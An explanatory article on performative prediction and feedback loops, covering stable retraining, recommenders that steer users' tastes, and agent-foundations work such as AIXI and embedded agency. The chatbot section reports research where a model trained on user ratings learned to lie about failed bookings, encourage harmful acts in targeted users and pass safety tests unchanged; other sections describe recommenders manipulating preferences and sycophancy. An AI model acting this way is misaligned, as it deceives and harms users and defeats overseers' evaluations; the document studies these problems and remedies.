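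If the coin's bias had stayed at 0.75, the forecast of 0.83 would have had an error of 0.194, worse than the stable forecast's. The 0.83 forecast does better only because it changes the coin's bias. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the current data "learning" and moving the data somewhere more favourable "steering". In a system that makes predictions about people, steering means changing the people.

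They also compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will die. If doctors respond to a bleak prediction by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct. Models that predict readmission can have the opposite problem. If the hospital arranges follow-up care for a patient predicted to be high-risk and the patient stays well, the prediction looks wrong. A model retrained on these records could learn that such patients are low-risk, and if the hospital then stopped the follow-up care, they would start being readmitted.

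### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Three quantities enter the condition:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a heap of earth.
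- m, the curvature, is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point.
- L, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.

Retraining converges to the same model from any starting point if ε < m/L. When two models are each retrained on the data they produce, the new distance between them is at most εL/m times the old one, and the condition makes this factor less than one. Strong curvature helps because the loss then rises steeply away from the best model, so a shift in the data moves that model only a little. Under a further condition on the loss, every stable model also lies within a distance proportional to ε/m of every performative optimum.

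Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the reaction has a sharp cutoff. In a traffic version, drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, and otherwise fill it. If the app predicts no jam, there is a jam. After retraining on that day's data, it predicts a jam with certainty, and the road is empty. Its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, because no forecast is stable.

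### Watch time

Hardt studies what happens when the system's influence is strong. In his main example, a platform predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the current prediction is f, people watch for αf* + βf minutes on average. The term αf* is the video's own contribution, which might reflect its quality, and β is the strength of the platform's influence.

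Retraining picks the new prediction a that minimises the average of (a − watch time)² + δa², where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the designers choose. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so the next prediction is (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ). With α and f* both equal to 1 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions in minutes are:

| Rounds of retraining | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 2, δ = 0 | β = 2, δ = 4 |
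|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 7 | 0.312 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 15 | 0.325 |
| Eventually | 2 | no limit | 1/3 |

With β = 0.5, the platform ends up correctly predicting that people will watch for two minutes. But one of those minutes is due to the platform's choice of where to show the video, rather than to the video itself. As in the river valley, this can't be detected from the prediction error.

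With β = 2, each extra minute of predicted watching produces two more minutes of actual watching, and the predictions grow without limit. Real viewers have limited time, so the straight-line response must fail at some point. A penalty of δ = 4 stops the growth. For squared error, the threshold m/L is 1, and the penalty raises it to 1 + δ = 5, which is above the sensitivity of 2. However, the penalty also makes the predictions inaccurate. When the platform predicts a third of a minute, people watch for 1 + 2/3 minutes, five times as long.

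Hardt answers that a platform often needs only the ranking of its videos, which stays the same if the penalty and the influence scale every prediction by the same factor. He argues that even if clicks are 90 per cent due to display and 10 per cent due to quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. He also proves that a platform does not need the penalty if it rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking then converges on that of the videos' own contributions however strong the positive influence is, although stronger influence slows the convergence.

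This reassurance depends on β being the same for all videos. Suppose a clip contributes 1 minute of its own with β = 0.5, and a lecture contributes 1.5 minutes and gains nothing from prominent display. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 for the clip and 1.5 for the lecture, so the platform ranks the clip first even though it contributes less. Hardt allows β to vary in this way and notes that the stable predictions then need not correspond to the videos' own contributions. A penalty of δ = 1 would put the lecture first, at 0.75 compared with 0.67, because it weakens the effect of past predictions. But a platform that doesn't know how β varies can't tell how large the penalty has to be.

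### Finding the system's own influence

A platform can estimate β from two rounds of retraining, just as the water program could estimate the farmers' reaction. The video's own contribution is the same in every round, so it cancels out when the platform subtracts one prediction from the next. Each change in the prediction is therefore β/(1 + δ) times the previous change.

The prediction has to change for the data to reveal the platform's influence, but retraining does not have to be converging. With β = 2 and no penalty, the rises of 2 and 4 in the table reveal that influence when the prediction is only 7 minutes.

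The calculation gives the wrong answer if outside conditions change between rounds. Suppose β is 0.5 and the predictions have gone from 1 to 1.5, as before, when a school holiday raises the video's own contribution to 1.25 minutes. The next prediction is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. Both rises are now 0.5, so the platform would conclude that β is 1, that the video contributes only half a minute, and that the predictions will never settle. In fact, they are approaching 2.5. Hardt shows that when both the influence and the outside conditions can vary, successive predictions are not enough to tell them apart without further assumptions. Fybish and Susnjak make the same distinction in medicine, where an ageing population changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital uses a model, while a triage model can change which patients arrive.

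Even when conditions change, retraining makes the effect of the first model fade if β stays far enough below 1 + δ. Two platforms that start with different predictions therefore end up with the same ones, though these may never settle. If conditions repeat with the seasons, so will the predictions.

### Models trained on their own text

The same mathematics applies to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. Fresh human text corresponds to the video's own contribution, and generated text corresponds to the model's influence. If 90 per cent of each round's training text comes from the latest model, then by Hardt's formula the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10 per cent per round and halves in about seven rounds. With no fresh text, the model does not change.

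Companies often keep old data and add to it. If they keep everything and one tenth of each addition is human text, the gap shrinks roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These results assume unlimited data, perfect training and a fixed standard of human text. They therefore leave out sampling errors, which can make rare expressions disappear as models train on one another's output (model collapse).

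### Stability without assumptions about people

The convergence condition ε < m/L rules out the sharp cutoffs that many institutions use. Schools, for instance, may offer extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below some value. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the restriction by letting the learner choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

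The proof uses regret, the difference between a learner's total loss over many rounds and the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Many standard algorithms keep regret small even if someone picks each round's data after seeing the model, so they also keep it small when people react to predictions. If a learner saves the model from each of T rounds and deploys one of them at random, the mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. If the learner retrains on all past data with a suitably curved loss, this gap shrinks roughly as log T divided by T. The result needs no assumption about how people respond. It also covers several companies that influence the same people, if each uses a low-regret algorithm.

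In the traffic example, retraining on all past days instead of only the latest one gives forecasts of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. Jams occur on about half the days, so no fixed forecast would have fitted those days better. The result is stable and, in the limit, optimal, but it is useless to a driver, who hears "about fifty-fifty" every morning even though the road will be jammed or empty depending on which side of one half the forecast falls.

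Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that when people react too strongly to meet the convergence condition, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. They also note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, and they leave open which kinds of human response would make stable models good.

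### Changing people and learning about them

Most results so far are about systems that can observe everyone they affect. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies what a system can learn from a sample of people who have already reacted to it. For example, a navigation company might test a model on drivers in San Francisco and then release it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model predicts well in the test and fails after release.

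Researchers have proved limits on how much worse a model can perform on the population than on the sample it learns from. These limits become looser as predictions change the data of a larger share of the people in the sample, so they guarantee less about the model's performance on the population.

They illustrate this with records from the German Federal Employment Agency, where a model predicts who will stay unemployed and the agency offers training to those at highest risk. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3 per cent, had at least one change in their recorded characteristics after 14 days. With 95 per cent confidence, the retrained model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Of this bound, 0.29 comes from people's changes and 0.01 from sampling error. A model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, so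 the bound is weak even though few people changed.

Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to between 1 and 50 per cent of a separate group of 41,585 people, starting with those at highest risk. They assumed that training always led to a job. The limit on the error rose as more people received training.

The study uses real records, but the feedback is largely assumed. Rodemann and colleagues call it "a mere illustration", since a real application would need a history of past predictions, which agencies seldom have. The figures are also upper bounds on the error, which could be much smaller. The trade-off doesn't mean that the agency should train fewer people. If half of the people it trained found work because of the training, the agency would have done its job, even though its forecasts might become less reliable.

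Rodemann and colleagues advise using the first model, trained before anyone had reacted, on the wider population, and using the later samples to estimate how strongly people respond. This seems to conflict with Hardt, who expects retraining to recover what is true of the videos themselves. But Hardt assumes that reactions take a simple, known form and that the learner has unlimited data, while Rodemann and colleagues assume little about the form and work with a limited sample. A platform with years of data on one kind of reaction may be closer to Hardt's case, and an agency launching a new programme is closer to theirs.

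### What researchers have measured

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on how people and learning algorithms continually influence each other. The strongest evidence is for the algorithms' influence on people. In one experiment, Twitter gave some users a personalised feed and showed others posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and it amplified those from mainstream right-wing parties more than those from left-wing ones. Because the experiment was controlled, the difference can be attributed to the feed.

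Observational studies are harder to interpret because people who follow recommendations may already differ from those who don't. For example, users of a music platform who saw recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more alike. A study of YouTube found that recommendations can contribute to political polarisation, mainly through users' existing preferences.

Most evidence about the full loop comes from simulations. One group of researchers simulated a program that sends police to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, their reports become the next training data, and the program sends officers back to the same districts. The simulated pattern of crime eventually diverged from the historical records to an unrealistic degree. The researchers could correct this by making the program give less weight to crimes it had helped to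 discover. In another simulation, navigation services could increase travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula to simulate applicants' reactions. Such studies can show that a loop is possible, but the researchers have to assume how strong the reaction is.

According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the available data usually show what users chose but not which recommendations they had seen first, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. To study the loop, researchers would need a record of each round's recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining that followed. Platforms own most of these data and rarely publish them, so the measured effects mostly cover only parts of the loop, which Bateson called arcs of circuits. A platform with the right logs could try Hardt's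 two-step calculation on itself, but outside researchers generally could not.

### How learning differs when the data react

A causally embedded system can use the same learning algorithm as any other. The video platform computes an average in each round, just as it would with a fixed archive, but the result means something different. The model that best fits fixed data is also the best one to deploy, but when the data depend on the deployed model, the best fit is only the best response to the data that the current model produced.

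More data of the same kind cannot close this gap. Data from ten million more viewers who saw the same prediction would give the platform a more precise average, but the average alone would not show how long they would have watched under a different prediction. To find out, the platform has to assume a model of how people react or try another prediction on at least some viewers. Each trial may also change the people involved, so a learner has to decide how often to deploy an updated model, a choice that does not arise with fixed data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, updating after every new case works well when people react weakly, but when they react strongly it is better to collect more data before each release.

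These problems differ from supervised learning, but Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that any of them can be rewritten as reinforcement learning, with the choice of model as the action. The difference from supervised learning shrinks as ε approaches zero, because D(θ) becomes a fixed distribution and the stable model, the performative optimum and the ordinary solution become the same. When ε is larger, the designers have to choose which of them to pursue. Plain retraining searches for a stable model, whereas a reinforcement learner rewarded for accurate predictions would search for the optimum, which in the coin example meant making the coin more lopsided.

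## When feedback rewards changing people

A recommender that accounts for the later effects of its own actions can find ways to steer people, while plain retraining does not search for them.

A hypothetical video recommender has two strategies. Serving a viewer's existing tastes earns 6 clicks a week. Steering the viewer toward one kind of video earns 4 clicks a week for three weeks, while their tastes narrow, and 8 a week after that. Over three weeks, serving earns 18 clicks and steering earns 12. Over ten weeks, serving earns 60 and steering earns 12 + 7 × 8 = 68. The two strategies tie at six weeks. The objective is clicks in every case, and only the horizon (the period over which the recommender adds up its reward) differs.

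Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider simple models in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon. The reward is the person's own rating at each moment, so after the change the person rates everything by their new preferences.

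### The first experiments

In 2020 Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would act on such an incentive. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. Its training counted only the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

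They then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated. Each agent's training still counted only the current round's reward, but selection favoured agents that had given up immediate reward to get more later.

They found a similar effect on a simulated news site, where 20 recommenders chose articles for several types of reader. The simulation made readers more interested in any topic they saw, and readers came back more often if the top article suited them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically ended up consisting of a single type of reader. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training increased the change in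 readers' interests only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items closer to that direction. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the available content to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

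The table shows total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The first column of scores is based on users' tastes when they made each choice. The other two are based on the same choices, but use the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
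| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its choices had no value when judged by the tastes users started with. It moved most users to the same part of the circle. The short-horizon recommender moved them the same way, though less. The researchers chose a setting in which steering users would be rewarded, so the result shows that a recommender can learn to steer. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

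### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbot users can supply a similar reward by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

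Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and rated the lie more highly. When users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead enjoyed themselves at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This scenario is the closest to the clicks example, because the model earns its reward by changing what the user does. The researchers concede that its set-up is unrealistic.

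In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement. Williams and colleagues then arranged for only 2 per cent of users to reward such advice. The model learned to identify these users from their background details and gave everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

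Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not detect the problem. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, did little to change the behaviour in the therapy conversations but made the model look safer on the tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking scenario the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

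No real users took part. The evidence from products is thinner, but developers have reported related problems. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic because a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in production whose developers tried to predict ratings and continued use, but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom rated a clarifying question. The developers now use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

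*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites a similar experience from Han and colleagues (2025), who trained on live users' positive reactions and reported an improvement, but also pressure on the model to exploit the reward. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods, so that designers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and reward or penalise that behaviour separately. All these reports concern models that exploited what people already like, so they are not evidence that the products changed anyone's preferences.

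Sycophancy in a finished model is also poor evidence that it learned to flatter from people's ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes some of it to preference training, the stage at which a model learns from people's choices between answers, and proposes a correction that stops this stage from increasing agreement with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But these models learned from fixed sets of ranked answers, not in repeated rounds from people whose reactions they could influence, so the result neither confirms nor refutes what Williams and colleagues found in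 simulation.

### Short horizons

The simplest remedy is to stop the system from counting distant rewards. In the clicks example, serving is the better strategy for any horizon below six weeks.

A short horizon can also encourage influence that a longer one would rule out. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as the example in their 2024 paper. Suppose sensational headlines always get one more click than honest ones in the current week, but readers who have seen them lose trust and click two fewer times in every later week. If honest headlines get 6 clicks a week, they get 60 over ten weeks, while sensational ones get 7 + 9 × 5 = 52. A recommender that looks one week ahead would still choose the sensational ones every time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. With these invented numbers, a three-week horizon would avoid both clickbait and steering, but designers would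 have to know the numbers to choose it.

Short horizons protect chatbot users even less. The manipulation Williams and colleagues observed emerged with horizons of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns didn't make it noticeably worse, because the training was too unstable. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, points out that rewards for the next turn favour validation over answers that would help the person more later.

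It is also hard to be sure that a horizon is short. If a company trains each version of the recommender on one week's clicks but keeps whichever version has the most clicks after ten weeks, it will select the steering version. Krueger and colleagues found this effect with population-based training. They also found a problem with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Even when the agent counted only the current reward, it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so the reward from cooperating in the previous round makes cooperating again look better than it is.

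Developers also have reasons to lengthen the reward horizon. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained an agent against a learned simulator of user engagement. Over ten simulated turns, the agent collected more reward than a model trained by imitation. The paper does not test whether such an agent would steer real people.

### Learning from some people and serving others

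Another remedy keeps a system from collecting the reward for changing people. Krueger and colleagues' version, context swapping, rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. If ten recommenders swap audiences every week, one that pushes a single kind of video earns 4 clicks that week, and the recommenders that are later assigned its viewers earn the 8 clicks a week that follow.

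Context swapping greatly reduced the unwanted cooperation in the small tests but failed on the simulated news site. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran that simulation with 100 random starts. Swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first but led to more change in the end. Learning from varied audiences made the recommenders more accurate, so they kept showing readers the same topics, which strengthened their interest in those topics.

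A chatbot developer can train the model on feedback from paid raters instead of users, so that the people who judge its answers are not the people it talks to. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the model to target individuals, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. They cite an experiment with real people in which training on raters' judgements taught models to make wrong answers more convincing.

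The separation also gives up personalisation, because a personalised system must learn from the person it serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own ends and then appears to serve those wishes.

### Penalties for changing preferences

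Designers can also penalize the system for changing people. In the clicks example, steering gains 8 clicks over ten weeks, so a one-time penalty of 9 clicks for narrowing a viewer's tastes would make serving the better strategy. Over twenty weeks, steering gains 28 clicks, so the same penalty is too small. A penalty of 2 clicks for each week the tastes stay narrow is enough over any period.

The penalised recommenders in the table are rewarded for recommending items that would also have suited the user's starting tastes and the tastes the user would have developed if shown random items. With a long horizon, this largely prevented the shift. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that earns money from engagement might not accept that loss.

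A real platform cannot observe tastes and has to estimate them from behaviour. The researchers trained a neural network to do this from 7,500 simulated histories. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they understated the damage. Measured against users' starting tastes, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender had an estimated score of 1.28, while its true score was −0.08.

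The penalty also needs a baseline for how people would have changed without the system. Random recommendations provide only a crude one. A platform could compare its users with a group that gets no recommendations, but Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that such a group is never isolated, because its members react to what everyone else chooses.

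Using a person's starting tastes as the standard avoids that problem but treats every later change as suspect. *HorizonBench* (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and recorded how their preferences changed around planned life events. In a separate test on generated conversations, all 25 leading language models chose the user's abandoned preferences more often than chance errors would predict. A penalty tied to old preferences would make a system more prone to this mistake. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests tracking people over longer periods and penalising specific harms, such as a loss of skill. This would avoid penalising ordinary changes of mind, provided someone can list and measure the harms.

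### Rewards that leave out some effects

Farquhar and colleagues remove the system's incentive to change people instead of punishing the change. Their method is for parts of the world they call delicate, meaning easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Designers map causes and effects and mark the delicate parts. The system then gets credit only for reward that its actions produce through paths that avoid those parts.

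In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to help them out of the river.

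In the clicks example, the method scores each video as if the viewer's tastes had not changed. Pushing one kind of video then scores 4 clicks every week, or 40 over ten weeks, compared with 60 for serving. Serving scores higher over any length of time. The recommender can still adapt if the viewer's tastes narrow for some other reason.

On the simulated news site, the method slowed the change in readers' interests but did not stop it. Even random recommendations altered interests, because the simulated readers grew to like whatever they saw. The method caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues consider hard to prove. Their method also needs a correct causal map and some way to observe the delicate state. Experiments alone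 generally cannot isolate these effects over several steps, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Which changes are legitimate

With all these remedies, someone still has to decide which changes in people to prevent. A music service that introduces a listener to opera might earn 4 clicks a week for three weeks and 8 a week after that, the same as the recommender that narrows tastes, so the clicks alone can't distinguish the two. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal models, where the influence can look welcome if the same numbers are given a different story.

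In the main example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates conspiracy content at −100, but after seeing it once he would rate it at +100. A system that maximises the rating he gives at each moment will convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps. A system that uses his final opinion will convert him even with a horizon of one step. A system that uses his initial opinion won't convert him, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and pull him back if he changes his mind.

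Serving people's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even if he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. The most cautious objective lets a system act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. It would permit a lesson that a student approves of both at the time and after graduating. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. It might also require a tutor or therapist to do nothing when someone resists at first, even though the purpose of their work is to change that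 person.

One alternative is to judge how the change comes about. Krueger and colleagues do not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, how far participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Such tests suit a chatbot that lies or applies pressure, but they would be less useful for the video recommender, which steers people by choosing what to show and never has to say anything false.

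### Awareness of influence and safety

For causal embedding, these experiments do not support the hope of some advocates of embedded design that a system will act more safely if it represents its own place in the world. A recommender that models how its choices change viewers can calculate that changing them yields 68 clicks instead of 60.

Withholding information about people from the system is not a reliable defence either. Population-based training found the changes that increased reward without giving any recommender a model of its readers, and the chatbot learned from ratings alone to target 2 per cent of users. Designers also need an estimate of the system's influence to calculate a penalty or to exclude reward gained by changing people's tastes.

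In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained two long-horizon recommenders against the same learned model of how users change. The one rewarded only for engagement scored −1.24 when judged by users' starting tastes, compared with 5.61 for the one that was also penalized for shifting users' preferences. Both had the same information about their influence, so the difference came from the objective.

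## Agents that model themselves as part of the world

A recommender can model its influence on viewers without modeling itself. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, study how a system could reason about a world it is part of. Their work concerns embedding in the computational sense, and most of it describes ideal agents that no one could build.

### AIXI

The purest external optimiser is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an unknown environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. It drops the programs that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest total reward, averaged by weight over the remaining programs.

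Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Opening a valve would earn 1 point under the first program and 10 under the second, while keeping it shut earns 2 under both. Opening has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 points, so AIXI opens the valve. If it receives 1 point, it rules out the second program and keeps the valve shut from then on.

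Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could run. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so its list of possible worlds leaves out any world that contains AIXI. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent is made of a more powerful kind of stuff than its environment. If two AIXI agents meet, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other, and the proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate no longer applies.

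### Why the world does not fit inside the agent

An agent inside the world has a more basic problem, because it is smaller than the world. In the Game of Life, a short rule can generate a large world, but to forecast with that rule the agent also needs the current state of the cells. One cell's colour ten steps ahead depends on the current state of 441 cells, and a hundred steps ahead on 40,401. To forecast that one cell a hundred steps ahead, the agent would have to store all 40,401 states and finish the calculation before the hundred steps had passed.

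Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out the false ones. An embedded agent may be unable to store even one complete hypothesis that is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the search for usable models under this limit the problem of embedded world-models, one of four overlapping problem areas in their survey.

Another problem is decision theory. AIXI can compare actions because its environment is a function that takes an action and returns a result. An embedded agent's own choice is a fact about the world, and if the agent already knows that fact, it is unclear what "the result of choosing otherwise" means. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and is certain it will take the $5. The probability of taking the $10 is then zero, and calculating what would follow from taking it means dividing zero by zero.

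Agents that reason by proof can also end up taking the smaller bill. Suppose the agent looks for a proof that one bill is worth more to it than the other, and takes that bill. Consider the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this claim, it would take the $5. The claim would then be true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can prove the claim itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

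The remaining two areas concern trust. Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals. This includes corrigibility, or getting the successor to accept changes even when its goals give it a reason to resist. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a part that only tries to make money, which might propose plans that make money and destroy the world. An extensive search for good solutions can also produce such a part by accident.

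### An agent that has to keep learning

Of the four areas, Lewandowski and colleagues address only the size problem. Their grid world can carry out any computation, including the agent's. Some of the agent's cells take in signals from outside, others hold its internal state, and others send signals out. If the input cells are the only outside influence on the internal state during each update, the agent behaves exactly like a standard reinforcement learner with a partial view of its environment. The usual picture of an agent and its environment therefore remains valid as a description of one part of the world interacting with the rest.

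The construction sets limits that no designer can remove. An agent with ten on/off cells of internal state has 1,024 possible states. Without new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. The agent also has a minimum size, so it can't observe or alter arbitrarily fine detail. And each step of the agent may take several steps of the world, in which case the agent runs slower than its surroundings.

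Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity for such an agent. It uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that same behaviour given its past behaviour. If a stretch of future behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits given the past, its interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past does not help describe its future.

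They prove that the best possible score grows with the agent's capacity. This score is at most about equal to the capacity and at least a fixed fraction of it, so a larger agent can always use its extra capacity. They also claim that interactivity measures an ability to keep adapting, but describe this claim as "speculative and philosophical".

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so their learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. Alongside its policy, the agent has a predictor, which forecasts a weighted sum of the agent's own future inputs and outputs. At each step the algorithm does the following:

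1. It uses the current policy to generate a short sequence of future actions.
2. It runs two copies of the predictor along this sequence. One copy stays frozen, and the other keeps learning.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.
4. It takes one real action and updates the real predictor.

If the frozen copy's errors add up to 30 and the learning copy's to 12, the policy scores 18. The score therefore rewards behaviour that the predictor can't yet forecast but could learn to. It falls to zero if the predictor stops learning, because the two copies are then identical. It also falls if the policy stops changing, since the predictor can eventually learn to forecast what it does.

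In the experiment, the agent observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. The first used ReLU units, a common design that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Its score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The second was a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. It kept its score up by producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short stretch, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow all of it. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

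A deep linear network can represent no more functions than a single linear layer. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that depth helps because it lets training change the function faster. They also warn that the ReLU network's failure may be partly due to their training method. The method calculates adjustments through ten future steps, so training the deepest networks, which had four layers, is like training a 40-layer network and can be unstable. A linear policy may also have been easier to predict, because the predictor was linear in both cases.

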